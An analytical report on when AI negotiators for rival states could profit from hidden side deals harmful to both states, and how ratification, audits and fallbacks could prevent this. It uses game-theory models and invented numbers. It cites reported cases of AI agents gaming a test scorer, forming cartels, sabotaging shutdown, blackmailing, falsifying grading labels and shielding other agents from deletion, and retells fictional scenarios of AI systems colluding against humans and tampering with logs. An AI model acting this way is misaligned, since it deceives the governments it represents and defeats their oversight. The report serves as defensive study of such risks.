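# Collusion between AI negotiators acting for rival states: when it pays and which rules prevent it

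## Negotiators, the states they serve and the approval they need

States negotiate treaties through representatives, who until now have been people. Several governments already use AI systems to help their diplomats prepare, and a government could go further and let a system do the bargaining. Suppose two rival states each send an AI negotiator to work out a treaty limiting some weapon. The two systems trade proposals for a week and return with a text of several hundred pages. Both governments like it because the limits are about what each had hoped for and the inspections look strict. But neither government can tell whether the systems also agreed to something that both governments would have rejected had they understood it, such as a clause in a technical annex that sends every later dispute to the same two systems.

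No one is known to have caught AI negotiators colluding. An American and a Chinese system strike such a bargain in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote to make an argument. The question is when such a bargain would be worthwhile for the two negotiators, and which rules would expose or prevent it. Much of the groundwork predates AI, because human ambassadors also act for someone else and need approval at home for the agreements they negotiate.

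### Two tables

The usual starting point is the political scientist Robert Putnam's idea of a two-level game. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader who bargains at two tables. At Level I, the leader and foreign counterparts negotiate a tentative agreement. At Level II, legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers decide whether to accept it. This sequence is a simplification, because governments sound out opinion at home before they negotiate, and the expectation of a refusal can end talks without any vote.

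Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any process at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect, including but not limited to a vote in a senate. If a debtor country's government agrees to austerity with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. Ratification does not require democracy, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. So a treaty between a democracy and a dictatorship still has ratifiers on both sides, though they may be hard to identify from outside.

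Both sides must approve the identical text, so the ratifiers can only vote yes or no. If one legislature amends the treaty, that counts as rejecting it unless the other side accepts the change. The ratifiers therefore compare the treaty with having no agreement, rather than with a better treaty they can imagine. The win-set is the set of all agreements that would pass such a vote.

Putnam shows the consequences on a line along which any gain for one state is a loss for the other. As an invented example, let 0 be the best outcome for state X and 100 the best for state Y. X's ratifiers will accept anything from 0 to 60, and Y's will accept anything from 30 to 100. The two win-sets overlap between 30 and 60, and any treaty in that range can pass in both countries. Now suppose Y requires a larger majority for ratification, so that its ratifiers accept nothing below 45. The range shrinks to 45–60,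 which removes the treaties that were best for X. Y's negotiator can truthfully say that his ratifiers would reject anything lower. The American secretary of state made this kind of argument during the Panama Canal talks, when he warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy sixty-seven senators. But if Y tightens its rule again and its ratifiers accept nothing below 70, the win-sets no longer overlap and no treaty can pass.

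The diagram works only if ratifiers know where on the line a treaty lies. If a treaty looks like 50 to both legislatures but its real effect lies off the line and hurts both states, ratification protects neither state, because both legislatures vote as if the treaty were at 50.

Putnam distinguishes two ways a promise made at Level I can fail. In voluntary defection, a party breaks its word because it gains by doing so and nobody can enforce the contract. In involuntary defection, a negotiator means to keep the promise but cannot, because the ratifiers refuse. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a rule for valuing certain imports, but Congress would not ratify the change. An outsider may struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a negotiator who has changed his mind has good reason to blame his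 legislature.

A secret bargain between two negotiators runs little risk of involuntary defection while it stays hidden, because ratifiers cannot refuse a deal they do not see. Voluntary defection remains a risk, since neither negotiator can take the other to court.

### Bonn, 1978

Putnam built his theory around the 1978 Bonn summit, which at first looks like a conspiracy of negotiators. The German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The parties carried out almost all of these commitments.

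In Putnam's reconstruction, each government contained a faction that wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding but was too weak to get it alone. Each leader still seemed to be yielding to foreigners. Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into something he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder over oil imports.

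So negotiators on opposite sides of a table do help one another against opponents at home, and Putnam himself uses the word "collusion" for a mild version of it, in which each helps the other to get the final deal ratified. A monitor who treated every sign of friendliness between two negotiators as evidence of betrayal would have raised the alarm at Bonn, over a package whose terms were public and which the governments went on to implement. (Putnam is careful about one part of this. That the policies would not have been adopted without the summit is a counterfactual, and he says it is harder to establish than the rest.)

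### Negotiators with aims of their own

For most of his article, Putnam treats the chief negotiator as an honest broker with no policy views. He then drops this assumption as unrealistic and lists what a negotiator may want. One motive is to improve their standing at home, because a popular treaty wins votes. Another is to shift the domestic balance towards policies they already favour, as Schmidt did. The last is to pursue their own view of the national interest, which Putnam uses to explain Carter's efforts for the Panama Canal Treaty.

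A negotiator with his own aims can veto an agreement by refusing to submit it for ratification. Putnam's example is the Versailles Treaty. In 1919, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured ratifying it with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. Woodrow Wilson would not accept them, and the treaty failed in the Senate. The set of possible deals is therefore narrower than the overlap of the two win-sets, because each deal must also suit both negotiators.

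Wilson's veto could only rule out agreements. Concealment instead lets through agreements outside both win-sets, because the ratifiers misjudge what they are approving. This is the possibility that matters for AI negotiators. Putnam mostly assumes that constituents know what they are voting on, and his article does not work out what happens when they do not.

Economists would describe this in terms of principals and agents. The agent, here the negotiator, acts for the principal, here a government and, behind it, a legislature or a public. Agency slack is a negotiator's room to pursue aims other than the principal's without being stopped. It exists only when the agent wants something different from the principal and the principal either cannot see this or cannot do anything about it in time.

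A negotiator can have slack without lying to anyone. A voting example from Putnam shows this, although he meant it to show that division within a country can make agreement easier. There are two possible treaties, A and B. Of the ratifiers, 45 percent prefer A and would rather have no treaty than B. Another 45 percent prefer B and would rather have no treaty than A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would take A over no treaty. Either treaty would pass a yes-or-no vote with 55 percent. B would beat A by 55 to 45 in a direct contest, but the ratifiers vote only on the treaty the negotiator brings home. If he favours A, he can bring home A and it will become law.

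A government could try to remove the slack with strict instructions, but Putnam points out that binding instructions issued in advance may rule out agreements that both countries would have ratified. Complexity adds a less welcome kind of slack. Putnam cites Gilbert Winham, a scholar of trade negotiations, who observed that a complicated subject strengthens a negotiator against his own organisation. An AI system that can draft and cross-reference hundreds of pages overnight would increase that advantage, unless the government has comparable help reading them.

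Principals and agents also form chains. The public elects a legislature, the legislature authorises and oversees a government, and the government instructs a negotiator. Slack can arise at each link. Putnam's chief negotiator is typically a head of government, so he focuses on the link between the government and the people it answers to. This report focuses on the next link down, between a government and the AI system that bargains for it. The higher links still matter because ratification happens there, and a legislature will have trouble spotting a clause that the government presenting the treaty has itself misread.

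The motives Putnam attributes to human negotiators do not carry over unchanged to an AI system. He expects a negotiator to put domestic politics first, partly because the negotiator's own job depends on it. An AI system holds no elected office. Its government can replace it, but that may or may not influence how it behaves. Its aims, if it has any, come from its training and instructions. A system might learn to seek reviewers' approval for its agreements at the expense of what the reviewers care about. Testing whether real systems do this would require experiments, because Putnam's theory does not cover it.

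### What counts as a side deal

A side deal is a bargain between the two negotiators that both principals would reject if fully informed. It may be a hidden term, meaning a treaty provision whose real effect the ratifiers do not see, or an understanding outside the treaty text about what each negotiator will do later.

An ordinary compromise is not collusion, even a painful one. A negotiator might give up twenty missiles in return for tougher inspections. The government can read those terms and prefers them to no treaty, even if it wanted to keep the missiles and get the inspections too, and even if a hard-liner calls the deal a betrayal.

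Collusion also differs from one negotiator outwitting the other. Suppose one system slips in a clause that exempts its own state's newest missile, and the other does not notice. The first state gains at the second's expense and would gladly ratify the text if it learned the truth. The losing state's negotiator would have objected if it had noticed the clause, so a sharper negotiator or a second reader would solve the problem. When two negotiators share a side deal, both know about the clause and want it to stay. States ordinarily rely on the other side's suspicion to expose faults in a text, but here the negotiators, who understand the text best, no longer provide that check.

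A government may also deceive its own legislature. Putnam mentions the arms-for-hostages dealings between the United States and Iran, which both governments seem to have favoured and which collapsed once the public heard of them. The dealings were secret and the wider public would have refused them, but they were not a side deal in the sense used here, because the governments knew what their negotiators were doing. Constitutional law and a free press are the remedy for that sort of secrecy. Closer government supervision of the negotiator would not help, since the government itself is hiding the deal.

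The definition is awkward to apply because ratifiers must accept or reject a treaty as a whole. Suppose the open terms are worth 10 to each state and the hidden clause reduces that value by 3. A fully informed legislature would still vote yes, since 7 is better than nothing, but it seems wrong to conclude that the clause is harmless. It makes more sense to apply the test to the negotiators' private bargain alone, by asking whether both governments would remove it if they could keep the rest of the treaty. In this example they would, so the clause is a side deal even though the treaty as a whole is worth having.

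### How much governments delegate

How much damage an unfaithful AI system could do depends on how much its state delegates to it. At the lowest of three levels, an adviser analyses positions and suggests moves, and a person does the talking. A drafter writes proposals or treaty language, which people check and send. An agent with authority to commit exchanges offers with the other side and can bind its state, at least provisionally. Two advisers that never communicate can each give bad advice, but they have no obvious way to strike a bargain. Two drafters have at least a limited way to communicate through the texts that pass between them. Two agents with authority to commit can communicate directly and also conclude a bargain.

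Researchers know least about the last degree of delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on multi-party negotiation, compares AI advisers and coaches with AI delegates that act in a person's place. Its review of earlier work cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which handed over decision authority in a structured way. It also notes that people who delegate shared tasks can lose the mutual awareness from which they infer what a counterpart intends. A government that delegates negotiation to an AI may therefore miss impressions that would have made it suspicious.

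Nearly all the publicly reported uses of AI in negotiations in 2025 and 2026 are advisory, with some drafting. Some of the most favourable accounts come from climate negotiators. A Gambian official who was negotiating alone told the World Economic Forum, in *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), that an AI support tool felt like having someone with him in the room. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Algorithms and the Future of Global Diplomacy* (2026), an official of the German Federal Foreign Office described using AI to process large volumes of documents and to support negotiations. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built his own "second brain" from open-source software to curate speeches and transcripts. "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability," he says in The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026).

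The clearest account of drafting comes from Kirill Dmitriev, Russian President Vladimir Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation. In November 2026 he told reporters that one can load data into a neural network, ask what an agreement, such as a diplomatic one, would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully. He added that people must always check the result, according to the news agency ПРАЙМ, in *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026). Dmitriev named no treaty drafted this way, so his remarks are evidence only of an attitude and perhaps a habit.

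The United States has the best-documented programme, but very little of what it has published concerns bargaining. The Technology Modernization Fund, a federal funding programme, reports that the State Department's chat tool has reached 62,000 employees. *Leading from the Edge* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) describes chatbots for negotiation training that diplomats built at a hackathon in autumn 2025. In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, likened AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, to an "executive assistant", and FedScoop described the department as still exploring them. MeriTalk reported that the department's data and AI strategy foresees agents for administrative workflows, crisis response and the oversight of foreign aid, a list that does not include treaty negotiation.

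None of these sources describes a government that has given an AI system authority to commit it to anything, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that no government has done so. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that the most consequential deployments in foreign policy are the least visible, because states hide their methods and vendors have contractual reasons to keep quiet. A ministry that let a system trade offers with a rival would be unlikely to announce it. There is also not much of a public rule against the practice. According to the US treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But bargaining over a treaty is not obviously a military decision,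 even when the treaty is about weapons.

Formal authority may also be a poor guide to how much an AI negotiator decides. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) sketches a scenario he calls a radical future, in which AI models guide states and play mostly against other models, too fast for leaders to follow. He describes his own trials with three chatbots as anecdotal, and he doubts that leaders would ever hand over strategy completely. But he points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people who face exhausting and uncertain thinking let the model do it for them. If a minister signs a four-hundred-page annex that an AI system drafted and nobody in the ministry has worked through, the system has something close to authority to commit the state, although on paper it only drafts.

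The two sides may also use much the same AI system. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared vendors and common model families can make failures correlate across ministries and allies. The NYU Center on International Cooperation, which wants governments to pilot AI agents for diplomats, worries that delegations' framings and language will converge if they all use similar tools. Neither is writing about collusion, and rival states have more reason than allies to avoid a common supplier. Still, two negotiators built on related models might anticipate each other's choices with little or no communication, and a government that monitored only their messages could miss this.

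## When both negotiators gain from a deal that both states would reject

### Dividing a fixed sum

Rivalry between two states protects against collusion by their negotiators when a treaty only divides a fixed sum, because whatever one state wins, the other loses. Suppose states X and Y are dividing 100 units and the honest outcome is 50 each. A secret change to 60 for X and 40 for Y harms Y but benefits X, and any other change also favours one of the two. No change to the division can therefore be a side deal that both states would reject.

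Y's negotiator can still betray Y, for example by taking a bribe to accept 40, but X profits from that.

A treaty can hurt both states only if it also covers an issue on which they are not rivals. Arms treaties cover many such issues. For example, two states that disagree about missile numbers both lose if inspections miss cheating, or if the text is too tangled for either government to amend. Collusion becomes possible when a change that hurts both states on such an issue also benefits both negotiators.

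### A clause that costs both states

Suppose an honest treaty is worth 50 to each state, and no agreement is worth 30. The treaty also has a technical term, t, which the negotiators can set anywhere from 0 to 1. This term reduces the treaty's value to each state by 40t and gives each negotiator a private benefit of 10t. For example, t could be the share of future disputes that the treaty sends to the two AI systems that drafted it. At t = 0, the governments settle all disputes themselves. At t = 1, the AI systems settle all of them, and the treaty is worth only 10 to each state, compared with 30 for no treaty.

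Whether a negotiator wants this clause depends on its loyalty weight, α, which is how much it values one unit of its own state's payoff compared with one unit of private gain. Its total payoff is

α(50 − 40t) + 10t = 50α + (10 − 40α)t.

The negotiator's net gain from the clause is therefore (10 − 40α)t, which is positive only if α is below 0.25. With α = 0.1 and t = 1, the negotiator gains 10 privately and counts its state's loss of 40 as a loss of 4, so its net gain is 6.

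| Loyalty weight α | Private gain at t = 1 | State's loss as the negotiator values it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | −30 |

The threshold of 0.25 is the private gain divided by the state's loss, 10/40, so it changes with the clause. If each state lost 400, only a negotiator with α below 0.025 would want the clause. If each state lost 5, the threshold would be 2, and even a negotiator that cared more about its state than about itself could want it. More negotiators would therefore accept a clause that does modest harm than one that does severe harm.

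The gain rises linearly with t, so a negotiator below the threshold does best at t = 1. Only something outside this calculation, such as a penalty for being caught or ratifiers who would notice a large t, gives it a reason to choose a lower t.

A government would also have trouble estimating α by watching the talks. A negotiator with α = 0.1 still prefers 60 units for its state to 50, and a treaty worth 50 to no treaty, so when no private gain is at stake, it seeks the same terms as a perfectly loyal negotiator. If a system fights hard over missile numbers, the government can infer that α is above zero, but not that it is above 0.25.

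### When one negotiator is more loyal

Either negotiator can keep the clause out of the text, so it goes in only if both agree. Suppose X's negotiator has a weight of 0.1 and Y's has 0.3. At t = 1, X's negotiator gains 6 and Y's loses 2, so Y's negotiator refuses unless X's negotiator compensates it.

X's negotiator will give up at most 6, and Y's must receive at least 2. The deal therefore works only if k, the share of a secret transfer's value that reaches the recipient, is at least one third. If k is 0.5, a transfer of between 4 and 6 satisfies both negotiators. If k is 0.2, even a transfer of 6 delivers only 1.2, and the deal fails. A negotiator with a weight above 0.4 would need to receive more than 6 to accept the deal, so X's negotiator could not get its agreement even if the transfer lost no value. For AI systems, the transfer might be a larger role in the dispute body or help in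 a later negotiation.

This assumes that the open terms stay at 50–50. If the negotiators can change those terms as well, X's negotiator can compensate Y's by giving up part of X's share. X's negotiator loses only 0.7 by conceding 7 units to Y, because it gives X's interests so little weight. Y's negotiator gains 2.1 from the same 7 units, which more than offsets its loss of 2. X ends up with 3 and Y with 17, so both states are still worse off than with no treaty. The fixed sum gave the negotiators nothing to collude about, but here it lets one compensate the other. However, X's government would see an open share of 43 where it had expected 50, and could ask why its negotiator gave so much away.

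### What an AI system could gain

A corrupt ambassador might want money or a job. It is less obvious what the 10t would be for an AI system. For the example to apply, the AI's choices must consistently favour something that its state does not value as much, but the AI need not feel anything.

Training could create such a preference if a developer rewards a negotiating system whenever talks end in a signature. A developer might do this because signatures are easy to count, while the quality of a treaty may take years to show. Two systems trained this way would both benefit from a vague clause that each government could read in its own favour, and the governments would be harmed when they later disagreed about what it meant. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares specifying a reward to writing a contract that cannot cover every case, which leaves designers unsure what the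 system is optimising. The two systems might also agree on vague wording without colluding, simply because they share the same defect, but the states would suffer the same harm.

States have another reason not to reward agreement for its own sake. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a principal can gain by handing a negotiation to an agent with different incentives, and they note that principals often prefer an agent who is less desperate to settle. In principle, a designer can choose an AI's preferences much more freely than an employer can choose a person's. But if both states pick very stubborn negotiators, the talks may fail, and in the running example each state then gets 30 instead of 50. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom.

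There is evidence that AI agents can come to treat a score as a shared goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes coordinated to trick the scorer of a cybersecurity test, though they were not negotiators and did not serve rival principals. Training also matters. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models formed illegal cartels in a business simulation after Anthropic had trained them on business tasks and to resist adversarial agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model. So a system's loyalty weight may depend partly on training choices that had nothing to do with diplomacy.

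The private gain could also be the developer's. For example, a treaty might require both states to verify compliance with software that only the negotiators' makers sell. The systems would not need aims of their own to agree to this, because they could be serving the companies that trained them. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a milder version in consumer markets, where AI shopping agents could favour certain marketplaces or a third party could manipulate their choices. A state would largely avoid this conflict of interest by building its own negotiator instead of buying one from a supplier with business in both countries.

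The remaining candidate is a goal of the system's own, such as continued operation or wider authority. There is some experimental evidence that AI systems pursue continued operation. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Claude tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail. The case for wider authority rests more on inference. A system with almost any goal could do more to achieve it if it handled more decisions.

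A negotiator's private goal can be unselfish. In simulations that Lynch and colleagues designed to find failures, a Google model secretly disabled an experiment it objected to on ethical grounds. Claude models asked to grade transcripts gave false labels when they expected training on the true label to remove behaviour they approved of. Suppose two negotiators both disapproved of a weapon that both governments wanted to keep. They might agree on an obscure clause that made it unusable, and each might believe it had done the right thing. This counts as private gain in the arithmetic because the states did not ask for it. Negotiators trained on similar material could more easily share a conviction like this than a desire for power.

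Some systems also seem to favour one another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found AI agents using various tactics to prevent the deletion of other agents, without being told to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that the models' private notes contained strategies for helping other AIs. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect this from models trained on human data, and Axios notes that apparent loyalty may be statistical mimicry. Mimicry would still matter if it affected the negotiators' choices. If each negotiator valued the other's private gain at half its own, the clause would be worth 15 to each instead of 10, and the loyalty threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

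This analysis treats α as fixed, which is doubtful. Hadfield and Koh cite work that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences. Anderson argues that an AI can acquire a harmful goal in one context without holding it in others, and that copies of a model exposed to the same context may change together. Two negotiators reading the same drafts share a context. Suppose each has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the threshold. Both would do so in one negotiation out of a hundred if the chances are independent, but in one out of ten if the systems always fail together.

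### Would misaligned systems side with each other?

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Some people who worry about such systems expect two of them to ally against humans even if rival developers built them. Humans control resources that both systems want and can switch both off, while a fight between the systems would harm both. The systems can also exchange proposals far faster than people can follow, so they can agree on how to divide the gains before their governments understand what is being negotiated.

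*AI 2027* tells a story in which, in one ending, the American and Chinese systems have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and an arms race follows. The systems then propose a peace under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces both of them. The governments believe it will work for the good of both countries, but it inherits the two systems' distorted values. The successor's goals are the hidden term of the deal, and avoiding a war with each other is part of what both systems gain.

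Two misaligned systems can gain from trade even if they have no more reason to share goals with each other than with humans. In the running example, each negotiator collects its own 10t and need not care what the other does with its share. Conflicting goals prevent a deal when the prize is a fixed sum. If each system wants sole control of the dispute body, one can gain only at the other's expense, and they have as little to collude about as their states do when dividing 100 units. Anderson describes such a conflict in an Anthropic experiment, where agents with incompatible instructions about the same code tried to shut one another down, in some cases with self-replicating malware.

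*AI-2027 Response* calls the cooperation between the American and Chinese systems implausible because of their substantial power imbalance and the frictions of negotiating. An imbalance would affect how the two systems divide the gain from a deal, but it would not remove that gain, and a weak system may accept a small share if its alternative is nothing. The imbalance would be a bigger problem after the deal, when the stronger system could break its promise. Frictions lower k and can prevent a deal in which one negotiator has to compensate the other.

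The most promising reply is that each system might gain more by exposing the other. An American system that brought Washington proof of a corrupt Chinese offer could win trust, and perhaps the wider authority it wanted, without sharing anything with the Chinese system. A negotiator with α = 0.1 would expose the offer if doing so were worth more to it than the 6 it would gain from the side deal. Governments can influence that choice through the rewards they offer.

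The AI Futures Project explored both possibilities in its fiction. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the misaligned Chinese system sides with a human government because that government can make it the better offer. The United States has a more capable AI and can give the Chinese system resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from AI Futures Project, includes an honest negotiator. An escaped American system called Agent-4 and a Chinese system called Deep-2 offer to divide the universe with Elara-3, the loyal American system. Deep-2 would get half of space, and the other two a quarter each. A public arms-control treaty would provide cover for the arrangement. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides to go along. The other two tell their host governments only about the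 treaty. The American government knows and accepts the terms, so the result is not quite a side deal. Elara-3's honesty protects the United States, but not China, from deception, because Washington does not want to tell Beijing.

The same scenario gives a reason to doubt that an AI always gains by exposing another. Earlier in the story, the US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own logs, and it draws attention to suspicious parts of Elara-3's record, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but a less decisive president might have left Elara-3 with a damaged reputation and no reward for its honesty. The story shows that the reply depends on humans being able to tell a true accusation from a false one, though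 it is not evidence of how real systems would behave.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for completely self-interested systems. He argues that people can readily prevent collusion among systems that only answer questions. His argument therefore supports keeping AI systems in an advisory role, but it is less reassuring about two negotiators with authority to commit their states.

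### Rival leaders against a domestic audience

Two adversaries can also help each other without trust, shared goals or even an agreement. In the conference slides *Collusion Among Adversaries*, Malis (2025) models human leaders who do this. Leaders who want a war sometimes provoke the enemy into moving first, and Malis starts by asking why the enemy would go along with it.

The model has a home leader, a foreign leader and a domestic actor whose support the home leader wants. The domestic actor could be a legislature, an electorate or a civilian government dealing with its own generals. Events unfold in this order:

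1. Each leader privately learns how willing he or she is to attack.
2. The home leader sends the foreign leader a private message, either provocative or reassuring, which costs nothing to send.
3. The foreign leader mobilises or does not.
4. The domestic actor mobilises in support of the home leader or does not.
5. Both leaders decide at the same moment whether to attack.

Peace is worth 0 to everyone. War costs κ, and mobilising beforehand reduces a leader's cost by δ. The domestic actor gets only a small fraction, φ, of that reduction. Failing to fight back against an attack costs λ, and attacking an opponent who does not fight back brings a bonus, b. (Malis writes the bonus as α, but it is unrelated to the loyalty weight.) Each leader's willingness to attack, θ, is added to the leader's payoff from fighting. Malis assumes that λ > κ > δ > b > 0. The domestic actor therefore prefers fighting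 back to leaving an attack unanswered, and prefers peace to war even after mobilisation, while leaders gain more from mobilising than from the bonus. Malis also assumes that even the most reluctant leader would fight if certain of an attack.

A home leader with θ below κ − δ prefers peace and sends reassurance. One with a higher θ sends a provocation. She fights regardless of domestic support if θ is above κ − b, and only with that support if θ is between κ − δ and κ − b. A moderately willing foreign leader cannot tell whether a provocation is a bluff, so he mobilises to be safe. The domestic actor then supports the home leader because war is now coming anyway, even though the actor knows that the foreign leader was probably reacting to her provocation.

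An example with invented numbers shows who gains. Let κ = 10, δ = 6, b = 2, λ = 15 and φ = 0.1, and let the foreign leader's θ be 0. The home leader has a 60 percent chance of being reluctant (θ = 0), a 20 percent chance of being opportunistic (θ = 5) and a 20 percent chance of being determined (θ = 9). Each cell gives the payoffs of the home leader, the foreign leader and the domestic actor, in that order.

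| Home leader | No communication | Private message |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | Peace: 0, 0, 0 | Peace: 0, 0, 0 |
| Opportunistic | Peace: 0, 0, 0 | War: 1, −4, −9.4 |
| Determined | Surprise attack: 1, −15, −8 | War: 5, −4, −9.4 |
| Average | 0.2, −3, −1.6 | 1.2, −1.6, −3.8 |

On average, both leaders gain from the message and the domestic actor loses. The foreign leader gains by being ready for a determined opponent, but against an opportunist he ends up in a war he would otherwise have avoided. Malis uses the word "collusion" loosely here, since neither leader promises anything and one of them may regret the result.

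The same channel can also prevent wars. A foreign leader with θ = 2 would mobilise out of fear if he heard nothing, but does not mobilise if the message is reassuring. The domestic actor's average payoff then rises from −9.4 to −3.8. Malis finds that communication makes peace more likely if all levels of willingness are equally probable. Cutting off contact could therefore hurt the people it was meant to protect.

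Malis applies the model to the Ems Dispatch of 1870, with which Bismarck provoked France into a war that helped him unite the German states under Prussia. He also uses it to explain the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, after which Congress authorised President Johnson to use force. In his reading, the strategy failed in South Korea's martial law crisis of 2024. Yoon Suk Yeol's government tried to provoke North Korea, but Kim Jong Un did not mobilise, and the South Korean public saw no threat that would justify martial law.

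The model doesn't fully fit AI negotiators. Only the home side has a principal, so the model doesn't cover the case where both states lose to their own agents. The home leader's private motive is also a taste for conflict, which would be odd in a system deployed to negotiate a treaty. An earlier version that Malis presented in March 2025 is closer to the AI case, because the domestic audience decides whether to keep the leader, and the leader puts a high value on staying in office. An AI negotiator that acted to avoid replacement would have a similar motive. It might prompt the rival system to take a hard line, then cite this to its own government as proof that it needed a tougher and more autonomous negotiator.

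Disclosure might not stop this. When Malis lets the domestic actor hear the message too, either the leaders behave as before or the message becomes more effective, because a public provocation makes war look harder to avoid. A government could read every message between the two negotiators and still find that its best response was the one they wanted.

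## What ratification stops and what it lets through

### When the ratifiers see everything

A clause that harms both states still has to pass a vote in each. In the running example, where an honest treaty is worth 50 to each state and no agreement is worth 30, the technical term t reduces the treaty's value to each state by 40t and gives each negotiator 10t. Suppose both legislatures can see t and understand its effect, and each holds a single, final vote on the whole text.

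The governments will approve any treaty worth at least 30, so 50 − 40t must be at least 30 and t can be as high as 0.5. Two negotiators with loyalty weights below 0.25 will set t at exactly 0.5. Each state then gets 30, the same as if the talks had failed. The vote prevents a worse result, but the clause uses up the whole gain from agreement. The clause is a side deal even though nobody hid anything, because both governments would delete it if they could keep the rest of the treaty.

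This result has a precursor in the theory of school budgets. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a local referendum in which an official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget and voters either accept it or get a level set by law. The agenda setter, perhaps a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools, wants the largest budget that a majority will accept. The model assumes that he knows what the voters want, that everyone votes, and that the referendum is held only once.

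Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100, and every voter dislikes an overshoot as much as a shortfall of the same size. If the schools' fallback budget after a refusal is 60, a majority will accept 140. If the fallback is zero, a majority will accept 200. If it is 100 or more, the setter cannot get an increase. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, below the median ideal, a lower fallback never leads to a smaller approved budget. They suggested Oregon as a test because state law there tied each district's fallback to its 1916 spending, which no current official could influence. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, a separate study also published in 1978, found that control of the agenda alone can apparently control a group's decision in some circumstances, though the limits were still unknown.

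The two negotiators of a treaty both want a high t, so on that term they act as a single agenda setter facing two electorates. The single-setter model fits missile numbers less well, because there the negotiators have opposing instructions and restrain each other.

If having no agreement is worth d to each state, the highest t that can pass is (50 − d)/40. In a crisis that reduces d to 10, even fully informed legislatures would approve t = 1. If d is 45, they would reject any t above 0.125. Ratification therefore protects states less the worse off they would be without a treaty.

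The official in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot change what happens if a proposal fails, but a negotiator may be able to change what ratifiers believe would happen, as the two systems in *AI 2027* do by exaggerating each other's weapons. A government would be wise to get its estimate of what would happen without a treaty from someone other than its negotiator.

It could also improve the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal conclude, oddly, that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the schools then stay open after a "no" vote and the official can no longer threaten to close them. Two governments could similarly have people write a short, plain treaty first, worth perhaps 45 to each state, which would take effect if either legislature rejected the long one. But the rivals would have to agree on the short treaty, and they might fail.

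### When the clause is hidden

If the ratifiers cannot see t, they vote on a treaty they believe is worth 50. The negotiators can set t at 1, and each state then gets 10, which is 20 less than it would have got by refusing.

| Clause | t | Value to each state | Net gain to a negotiator with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Visible | 0.5 | 30 | 3 |
| Hidden | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Hiding the clause is risky because a legislature that discovers it before the vote will reject the treaty. A negotiator with α = 0.1 values the hidden deal at 11 (a private gain of 10 plus a tenth of its state's 10), the visible deal at 8 and a rejected treaty at 3. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding is worth 11 − 8p on average. This falls below 8 once p exceeds 0.375, so moderately good scrutiny is enough to make the negotiators stop hiding the clause, even without punishment.

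But the negotiators give up the hidden clause for the visible one at 0.5, which they still prefer to an honest treaty. Under a single final vote, even perfect detection would not bring t below 0.5. Audits that reveal hidden terms need to be paired with a voting rule or penalty that deals with visible ones.

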